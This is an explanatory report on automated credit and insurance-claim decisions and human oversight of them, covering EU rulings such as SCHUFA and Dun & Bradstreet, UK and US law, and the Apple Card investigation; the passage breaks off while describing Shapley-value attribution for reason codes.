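# Human oversight of AI in lending and insurance claims: where automated decisions should stop

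## How machines decide loans and claims, and where people step in

Automated decision-making in lending and insurance is the use of software to decide whether a bank lends and at what price, or whether an insurer pays a claim and how much. In the strict sense, a decision is automated only if software makes it without meaningful human involvement. Much of the argument over where to permit such decisions is about what counts as meaningful involvement, because nearly every lender and insurer has people somewhere in the process. Lenders have scored applicants statistically since the mid-twentieth century, and insurers have long paid simple claims by fixed rules. In the 2020s the software took on more tasks. It now reads payslips and medical records, drafts the recommendation that a loan officer signs, and in some firms carries out the next step as well.

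Most financial firms use some form of artificial intelligence (AI). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise UK finance, published their fourth survey of AI use in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), though the regulators warned that differences between the samples limit the comparison. These totals don't show whether people or machines make the decisions, because a bank whose programmers use a coding assistant counts as an AI user in the same way as a bank whose model turns down borrowers. The 2024 survey came closer to measuring this. In that survey, 55% of the AI uses that firms reported included some automated decision-making, according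 to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024).

### Four kinds of software

A rule engine applies conditions that staff wrote in advance, such as "reject if the applicant is under 18" or "pay only if the policy was in force on the date of the loss". The same facts always give the same result, and anyone with the rule book can trace the reason for it.

A statistical score is a number that a model calculates from patterns in past cases. Analysts supply records of old loans and their outcomes, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate repaid loans from unrepaid ones. The model then estimates a new applicant's risk, such as a 6% chance of default within a year. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 75% of the financial firms surveyed used this older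 kind of machine learning, commonly for fraud scoring and credit underwriting, according to Fintech News.

Language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text, can read documents and write about them. In lending and claims, they usually turn paperwork into data fields or summaries. About 71% of firms in the Cambridge survey used generative AI, the broader category that includes language models. A score may be badly wrong for a kind of person who is rare in the records, but language models can also make a new kind of mistake by producing a figure that appears in no document. European insurers rank such "hallucinations" as their top risk, according to *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026).

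An agent connects a language model to other systems so that it can take actions such as requesting a missing invoice, updating a record or ordering a payment. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) found that 52% of firms were experimenting with agents. UK firms tightly limit what agents can do. Among the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, as DIGIT reported. No more than 9% expected to use agents to initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

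### A loan application

Suppose a woman applies on her phone for a $10,000 loan. She enters her income, job, rent and the purpose of the loan. Software confirms her identity and fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. With her consent, it may also download recent transactions from her bank account. If she uploads payslips or statements, a language model or an older text-recognition program extracts the figures, and another program checks for forgery. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* describes how BCU Bank used such detectors to find signs like a repeated balance on a bank statement, and prevented $5.6 million in losses in the first nine months of 2025. Staff step in at this stage mainly for exceptions, such as a name that does not match, a page the software cannot read or a document that looks false.

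Next, a rule engine applies the lender's fixed conditions, such as a ceiling on debt relative to income. An applicant who fails one of them may be denied before any model scores her. If she passes, a model calculates her probability of default, meaning failure to repay on the agreed terms. No loan officer takes part in the calculation, but analysts have already chosen the data, built the model and tested it. People also continue to validate, monitor and govern the model, a process banks call model risk management.

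Lenders use the score to make decisions by setting a cutoff, the score or predicted probability at which approval changes to denial. Managers choose it by weighing expected losses against the business they would turn away. Many lenders set two cutoffs. Software approves applications on one side, denies those on the other, and refers those in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses risk. How wide the middle band should be depends on how precise the score is. Precision is a particular problem with thin files, which hold too little history to support a precise prediction.

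The underwriter can ask for more evidence, follow the system's recommendation or override it. On business loans, the underwriter may now start from a memo drafted by a language model. Forrester describes memos that draw on the borrower's documents, market data and news to give an overview, a risk analysis and a recommendation. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks are letting AI score business borrowers and draft these memos "often without updating their own rules". The banker who signs off formally makes the decision, but bases it on a file that software selected and condensed.

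Once a loan is approved, software prices it by placing the applicant in a band according to her score and looking up the interest rate. If the score overstates her risk, she gets the loan but pays a higher rate than she should, and she will probably never find out.

Finally, software fills in the notice. An approval states the rate and terms. Under US credit law, a denial or similarly unfavourable decision is an adverse action, and the lender must give reasons for it. Staff answer the calls that follow, and some lenders let applicants ask for reconsideration. If no employee handled the application between the form and the notice, this is called straight-through processing.

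### An insurance claim

A lender has to predict whether a borrower will repay, while an insurer handling a claim mostly has to establish what happened, whether the contract covers it and what it cost.

A policyholder whose kitchen pipe has burst reports the damage by phone, web form or chatbot and sends photographs and a plumber's invoice. A language model can pick out the date, the cause and the damaged items. Staff take over when the account is confused or the customer is in distress. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that some European insurers already have chatbots that give information on claims and systems that summarise customer calls in production. The survey itself, *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them used generative AI, but most were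 still testing whether it works.

A rule engine can handle the simple parts of the coverage check, such as whether the policy was in force, whether it covers water damage, and how much of the loss the policyholder must bear. Interpretation is harder. Many home policies cover a sudden burst and exclude a slow leak, and a photograph of a wet floor may fit either, so a claims handler often has to judge. Detailed recent figures on these steps come from health insurance, where 16 US states surveyed 93 insurers. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 20 were using, planning or exploring AI to determine whether a patient is eligible for a benefit, according to the regulators' memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025).

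To screen for fraud, a model scores each claim by comparing it with past frauds. An investigator looks into claims with high scores, and claims with low scores can be paid quickly. In the health survey, 38 of the 76 insurers reported using, planning or exploring AI that detects and refers possibly fraudulent claims, and 29 reported the same for automatic decisions on claims that raised no suspicion.

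The insurer then values the loss. Software can price the repair from a database of labour and material costs, and some insurers estimate damage from photographs. An adjuster, a person who assesses losses, inspects the larger or more unusual ones. Health insurers do something similar when they check the codes on a hospital's bill.

The last step is payment or denial, and insurers report using or considering AI far more often for approvals than for denials. The figures concern prior authorisation, an insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Humphreys counts 52 insurers using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval and 9 to review them for denial. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the staff report on the same survey by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, puts the figures at 68% and 12%. One insurer told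 the regulators that it forbids its doctors and hospitals to use AI to deny, delay or reduce a patient's services unless a qualified clinician reviews the decision.

That gap is evidence of caution, but it is weaker than it looks. DeFrain and colleagues defined AI as software that finds patterns without explicit programming, as distinct from software that follows predetermined rules. An insurer whose rule engine automatically denied requests could therefore truthfully report that it used no AI in denials. Software that only approves requests also influences denials, because human reviewers receive only the requests it did not approve, and they know this when they open them.

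### Where people can stand

A person who reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, such as the banker who signs the memo, is in the loop. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match forms of oversight to levels of risk. They assign this form to high- and medium-risk systems but concede that it causes delay. European insurers say they follow the same principle. Mitton and Smith found that these insurers have little interest in using agents for customer-facing work, although 49 of the 84 agent projects that DLA Piper counts in the EIOPA survey are customer-facing, most of them at an early stage.

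A person is "on the loop" when they monitor a running system and have the authority and practical ability to intervene. They watch approval rates, complaints and shifts in the mix of applicants, and rarely open an individual file. Monitoring can catch a fault that affects thousands of people but will usually miss one that affects a single borrower. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT. Among the US health insurers, 63 told regulators that they test for model drift (the loss of accuracy as conditions change), and 25 said that they do not.

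Reviewing referred cases is a separate job, though Kandikatla and Radeljić treat it as part of monitoring. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags the ones it cannot handle. Someone monitoring the system can choose which cases to check, but someone reviewing referrals sees only what the software flags, and so misses its mistakes in the cases it doesn't flag.

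In an appeal, a person reviews the decision after it is made, and only if the applicant asks. She must know that the decision went against her, have some idea why, and be able to correct the facts. People in the United States have a legal right to dispute their credit records. Humphreys reports that only 42% of the health insurers said consumers can correct the other data that insurers use in settling claims.

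Managers also exercise control when they choose the rules and the cutoff, or decide whether to run the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić call this human-in-command. Assigning someone to any oversight role does not prove that they check decisions. Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Courts and legislators have set different legal thresholds for such involvement. Human review is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

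### Who bears the cost of a mistake

When a lender wrongly approves a loan to someone who does not repay, it loses money, and the borrower may end up with a debt she cannot afford. A lender that wrongly denies a loan to someone who would have repaid forgoes a modest profit, while the applicant may lose the car she needs for work.

A lender's cutoff for approving loans trades off two kinds of error, lending to people who default and denying people who would repay. Let *g* be the lender's gain on a loan that the borrower repays, *l* its loss on a default and *p* the probability of default. Lending is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, that is, when *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain is $500 and the loss $6,000, the break-even probability is about 7.7%. A lender with that cutoff will deny applicants whose risk is 8%, although 92 of every 100 would repay.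 The policy is sound for the lender even though it wrongs those 92 people. A human reviewer can help them only by bringing in information that the score lacked.

The lender seldom learns who the 92 were. Rejected applicants leave no repayment record with the lender, so wrong and right denials look identical in its files. When analysts build the next model from the lender's own loans, they have outcomes only for people the old process approved. The lender can partly fix this by checking credit bureau data to see whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders, or by approving a small random sample below the cutoff and accepting the losses. Wrong approvals are easier to find because they show up as missed payments. Staff also learn mostly about wrong approvals, since a manager can trace a bad loan to the officer who approved it but can hardly ever trace a lost good customer to the officer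 who said no.

An insurer that pays a claim it did not owe bears the cost and may pass it on to other policyholders through premiums, while a wrong denial harms one household or one patient. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to US insurance legislators, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF of patients who had received a denial, rightly or wrongly. Of these patients, 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% had a decline in health and 55% paid more than they had expected.

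A claimant at least has a contract to point to and often knows the facts better than the insurer, so appeals can expose mistakes, but few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorisation denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to the KFF figures that Carroll cites. Appeals therefore reversed just under one in ten denials. The 81.7% overturn rate doesn't show how many of the denials that weren't appealed were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

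Because costs and feedback are so uneven, an obvious compromise is to let machines approve and require people to make denials. Insurers already tend to do this. But an automatic approval can still leave a borrower with a bad loan or a bad price, and a person who signs machine-sorted denials may add no judgment of their own. The compromise therefore doesn't settle which decisions a machine may complete alone or what a human check must include to count as one.

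## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as the decision

The leading European case on what counts as an automated decision began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers for banks and other businesses. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

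That left OQ with nobody to ask, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had not made any decision. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21) that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

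### Article 22

The outcome depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's explanatory recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

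Lawyers had long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) of the GDPR was a ban or only a right that a person had to invoke. The CJEU read it as a "prohibition in principle", which binds a company even if nobody complains. A lender that automates its refusals therefore needs one of the article's three exceptions from the start.

One exception covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Another covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided the law contains suitable safeguards. The last is explicit consent, which must be freely given. A bank will struggle to show that consent was free if it offers no other way to apply.

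A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Under all these exceptions, software can refuse an application before anyone has looked at it, and a person has to review the refusal only if the applicant asks.

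The article also applies to insurers, and its rules for health data are stricter. An insurer can let software alone decide a medical claim only if it has suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### From a score to a decision

Article 22 applied to SCHUFA only if there was a decision that was based solely on automated processing and significantly affected OQ. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The difficulty was whether the score itself was a decision.

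The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person even if they have no legal effect, and that under recital 71 a decision may "include a measure". It therefore concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore concluded that the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit and significantly affected the applicant, even though the bank, rather than SCHUFA, sent the refusal.

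The CJEU supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would create a "lacuna in legal protection". If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, the agency would escape the limits in Article 22, although its calculation had all but settled the outcome. The applicant could not demand an explanation of the logic from the agency, because the agency would have made no automated decision. She could perhaps demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not have the information. The judges also saw a risk that companies would circumvent the law by dividing the work between them.

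The argument from purpose is stronger than the argument from wording. If a bank acts on a credit score in the same way nearly every time, it has handed over the substance of the decision, even though in ordinary speech a score is not a decision until somebody acts on it. A rule that covered only whoever sent the applicant the decision letter would not address this.

The test is the ruling's weak point, because the CJEU took the finding about banks' behaviour from the Wiesbaden court and set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An agency can't tell from its own software whether it is making automated decisions, because the same score could be a decision for a bank that always follows it but only information for one that does not. The reasoning also reaches well beyond credit agencies. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection authority commented on the day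 of the judgment that AI systems often do similar preparatory work for decisions.

The ruling left credit scoring legal, but SCHUFA needed an exception to the prohibition on automated decisions. SCHUFA was not the company lending to OQ, and the Wiesbaden court thought that only a German statute could authorise the scoring. That statute regulates how scores are used but not how they are calculated, and the judges had serious doubts that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU returned that question to them, noting that if the statute was incompatible, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

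### When human involvement counts

Because Article 22 applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated, the simplest way to avoid it is to add a person. In joint guidelines of 2017, revised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for risky processing, and the authorities expect companies to record in it how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

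These criteria come close to the ordinary idea of a meaningful check, but they set no minimum time per file or minimum rate of overrides. A regulator would have to look at the files and what appears on a credit officer's screen to find out whether the officer meets the criteria.

Under the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling, a bank reviewer's sign-off does not stop the agency's credit score from counting as an automated decision if low scores still almost always lead to refusal.

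### What explanation the applicant can demand

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person it concerns can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not define that phrase. The main ruling on its meaning is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22, which arose from a dispute over an Austrian phone contract.

A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in 2019. CK still got no further information, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, considered that the agency had done enough.

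The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought that she needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the agency's scores under the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

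The CJEU instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. However complex its model, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible.

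The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might explain that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €300 a month higher or if a two-year-old unpaid bill had not been on her file. This is far more useful to most people than a formula, because an applicant who sees that the bill belongs to someone else knows what to contest.

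It is less useful for catching a company that gives a false account, which was the expert's concern. The CJEU dealt with this partly through other rights. A person can obtain the data held on her, including a credit profile the agency generated, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable profile. But an applicant who receives a clear and plausible explanation still can't test it against the model.

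If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. SCHUFA told OQ that its factors and weights were secret, but under this ruling an authority or court would decide how much of them OQ could see.

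Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had not adequately met its duties to inform customers about automated decisions (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company had automatically refused several customers' credit card applications although their credit was good. When they asked why, it answered with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen.

In a very similar case before the SCHUFA ruling, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not give a customer comprehensible reasons for automatically rejecting a credit card application, as *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* reports. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, names the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and notes that the customer had a good credit history and a high income.

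In both cases the reported fault was the poor explanation, not the use of software to refuse the card. The applicants in both cases had good credit, so they had an obvious reason to suspect a mistake. Someone with a middling record is less likely to question a standard refusal, and applicants have a right to an individual explanation only if they ask for one. US lenders, by contrast, must give reasons for a denial.

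### A right to review that does not depend on Article 22

A borrower loses the rights under Article 22 if the lender shows that a person took a real part in the decision. But Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision.

The borrower can then obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the loan decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her, where relevant, that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the outcome. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages,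 and member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

This right will probably matter more to most borrowers than the SCHUFA ruling. They don't have to prove how heavily the bank relied on a score, which they can't know, and the lender must tell them that the right exists. But the lender reviews its own decision, and the borrower still has to ask. If borrowers behave like American patients whose insurers deny them treatment, they usually won't ask. The EU AI Act separately regulates the scoring systems.

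### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets a company make significant decisions by software alone, without having to show contractual necessity, legal authorisation or consent. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions close to the old ones still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a British insurer has less freedom to automate medical claims than a British bank has to automate loan decisions.

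The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in it, a test the European authorities had put only in guidelines. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

For a loan applicant, the two systems differ less in practice than in principle. An EU bank that relies on the contract exception may, like a British bank, refuse her application automatically, but it must then offer her much the same review. The difference is that the EU bank must be able to show that it had grounds to automate, while the British bank must show that its safeguards work. This difference matters more to a credit agency, because it seldom has a contract with the people it scores. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it,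 so a British agency could still argue that its scores are not decisions.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025, in a package of amendments to EU data law called the Digital Omnibus. The package would have turned Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

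That second point matters a great deal to lenders because an employee can nearly always decide on a loan, so on a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would hardly ever apply. The 2017 guidelines are slightly less strict. Under them, large volumes can make routine human involvement impractical, but the company must consider less intrusive methods. The Commission's stated reason for the change was legal certainty. Some supporters want to go further and limit the article to decisions that determine a person's legal status or contractual rights, or have a comparably lasting effect.

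AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would make automated decisions easier where the law now generally bans them. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The Commission did not propose to abolish human intervention after a decision. The disagreement is about whether a bank should have to justify automating before it refuses anyone. The answer depends partly on how well review on request works, because if few people use it, the requirement to justify automation is most of the protection that remains.

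Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, appeared to have dropped the rewrite from their draft by March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Its central idea remained in a recital, however. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restates the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but also explains that a company may automate a decision a human could have made and should choose the least intrusive of equally effective systems. A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the planned changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22 and records no change to that recital.

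A recital can guide a court but cannot override the article it explains. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticises the Council for trimming the statute across the package, lengthening the recitals and leaving regulators to interpret them. The criticism has some merit for automated decisions, because a bank could cite such a recital to support automation and a regulator could answer that the article itself had not changed.

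The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament has yet to settle its own, but a joint draft from two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin only once Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the CJEU's reading of Article 22 stands for now.

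### Three lenders

When a lender buys scores from an agency and rejects everyone below a cutoff, with no employee involved, Article 22 clearly applies to both companies. The lender's refusal matches the regulation's own example of an automated decision, and the agency's score determines that refusal. The lender can argue that automation is necessary for the contract or ask for explicit consent, but either way it must provide a human reviewer to any refused applicant who wants one. The agency will probably need its own legal basis. Each company must explain the part of the process it controls.

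At another lender, staff look at every application and confirm 99% of the software's recommendations. That figure doesn't show how many refusals they overturn. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications and the software recommends approving 8,000 and refusing 2,000. Staff override 100 recommendations. If all 100 were refusals, staff approved 5% of the applicants the software would have turned away. If all 100 were approvals, every applicant with a low score was refused. Under the ruling, the share of recommended refusals that staff overturn matters more than the overall confirmation rate, because the CJEU asked what happens to applicants with insufficient scores. It is unsettled whether a 95% refusal rate among them would count as "almost all cases".

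Whether Article 22 also applies to the lender depends on how its staff work. A 99% confirmation rate could come from employees who confirm scores without checking them, or from careful employees with an accurate model. To tell them apart, a regulator could pull files in which a payslip or bank statement contradicted the score and see whether the reviewer noticed. If reviewers see only the score, or cannot change the outcome, the lender is making solely automated decisions, however many people it employs. If reviewers do assess the application themselves, Article 22 may apply to the agency but not to the lender, because low scores still almost always lead to refusal. The applicant can then get an explanation from the agency, the only company that knows how it calculated the score.

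The last lender has credit officers who weigh the score against income, recent bank transactions and the applicant's account of an old debt. Many people with low scores still get loans. Because a person makes the decision and the score does not determine it, Article 22 probably applies to neither company. A refused applicant can still obtain her data and, under the Consumer Credit Directive, an explanation and a review from the lender. But if the lender replaces the officers with software, its decisions become solely automated, even if the software weighs the same evidence.

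## Apple Card: giving reasons for a credit decision in the United States

US law lets a lender refuse an application using software alone. Unlike EU rules, US rules do not depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. The lender must, however, tell refused applicants why. Complaints about the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019, tested how much that requirement helps customers when a decision surprises them.

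### The complaints and the investigation

On 7 November 2019, a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that Goldman Sachs had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. He blamed sex discrimination. A customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had ten times his wife's limit and that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction", according to PaymentsJournal. Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

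The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in March 2021 in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants, met both companies and analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied before the complaints began.

The regulator's staff looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic, such as sex, in a lending decision. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group without adequate justification. The staff used regression, a statistical technique, to compare women with men while holding other differences constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no evidence of either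 kind of unlawful discrimination.

The bank could also name the factors, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments, behind every decision that people had complained about to the regulator. Spouses who shared their money typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had just one.

The analysis covered so many applications that it is good evidence the bank did not offer women less than men with the same credit record. It does not explain why the records differed. A wife whose name is not on the mortgage builds less credit history, so a lender that treats applicants with the same record alike may still offer her less than her husband. The regulator acknowledged more generally that even a lawful credit score can perpetuate past discrimination, because income, assets and credit history reflect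 it.

The regulator did fault the bank for how it explained and reconsidered its decisions. New cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit limits or interest rates. The bank dropped this rule in November 2019, after the publicity, and so showed that it could have reviewed terms sooner. It had been under pressure to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for customers who would be surprised by its decisions.

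But the bank had no legal duty to explain the disputed limits. Federal law required reasons when a lender denied credit, but not when it granted less than the customer wanted. A Senate committee had worried about a similar gap in the law on credit reports, according to a 2010 rule from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Lenders that offered worse terms to people with poor credit, instead of rejecting them, generally did not have to send the notice that was the law's "primary tool" for bringing mistakes in credit reports to light. Many such borrowers now get a separate notice about their credit report, but it does not have to give the lender's reasons.

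### What the lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and wanted refused applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to correct errors.

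Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help.

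A lender that counts the age of an applicant's car against her must tell her so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough. She may therefore learn which fact mattered without learning what would have been good enough. The EU's top court, by contrast, has suggested telling applicants how far a change in their data would have altered the result.

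The duty applies whether a person or software makes the decision. If a lender refuses a loan based on the score alone, the reasons must come from the score. If the score falls in a grey band and an underwriter then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to say so and disclose the credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires, because it may have refused the applicant for something outside the credit report, such as income. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the FCRA's notice duty also covers insurers that use credit reports.

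An applicant who finds a mistake in her credit report can dispute it, and the credit bureau must investigate. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 FTC finding that 5% of consumers' reports contained errors large enough to raise the cost of borrowing.

Neither act gives her a general right to have a person make or review the decision. If the bureau corrects her report, the lender doesn't have to reopen the application, and she may have to apply again. A bank can therefore comply with both acts without letting her speak to anyone who could change the outcome. The system depends heavily on the reasons being right, but in one respect she is better off than a European applicant relying on the GDPR, because the lender can't avoid giving reasons by putting an employee in the process.

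### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A lender using a traditional scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by simple subtraction. Suppose the lender awards points for three attributes and refuses anyone who scores below 120, and an applicant scores 90. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to rank her shortcomings. The lender can subtract her points on each attribute from the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or from the average among all applicants.

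| Attribute | Her points | Average, just passing | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 35 | 10 | 52 | 27 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 42 | 7 | 43 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 122 | 32 | 145 | 55 |

Software then turns the largest losses into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "late payments on accounts". She lost the most on her payment record when compared with applicants who just passed, but on card use when compared with everyone. A lender that gives two reasons will name the same two either way. If it gives only one, the reason in the letter depends on which comparison it uses.

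Once the lender has chosen the comparison, there is little room to dispute the reasons. Each attribute earns the same points whatever else is in the file, so anyone with the scorecard can check the reasons.

### When the model has no points to count

Many newer models don't give each attribute a fixed number of points. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, add up the results of many small decision trees, so the effect of heavy card use can depend on how long the applicant has had credit. The lender therefore needs an attribution method, a procedure that divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the factors.

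A common choice is the Shapley value, from game theory. The calculation starts with the reference profile and switches its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Each factor's share is its average effect over all possible orders of switching. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a version of this method for credit notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

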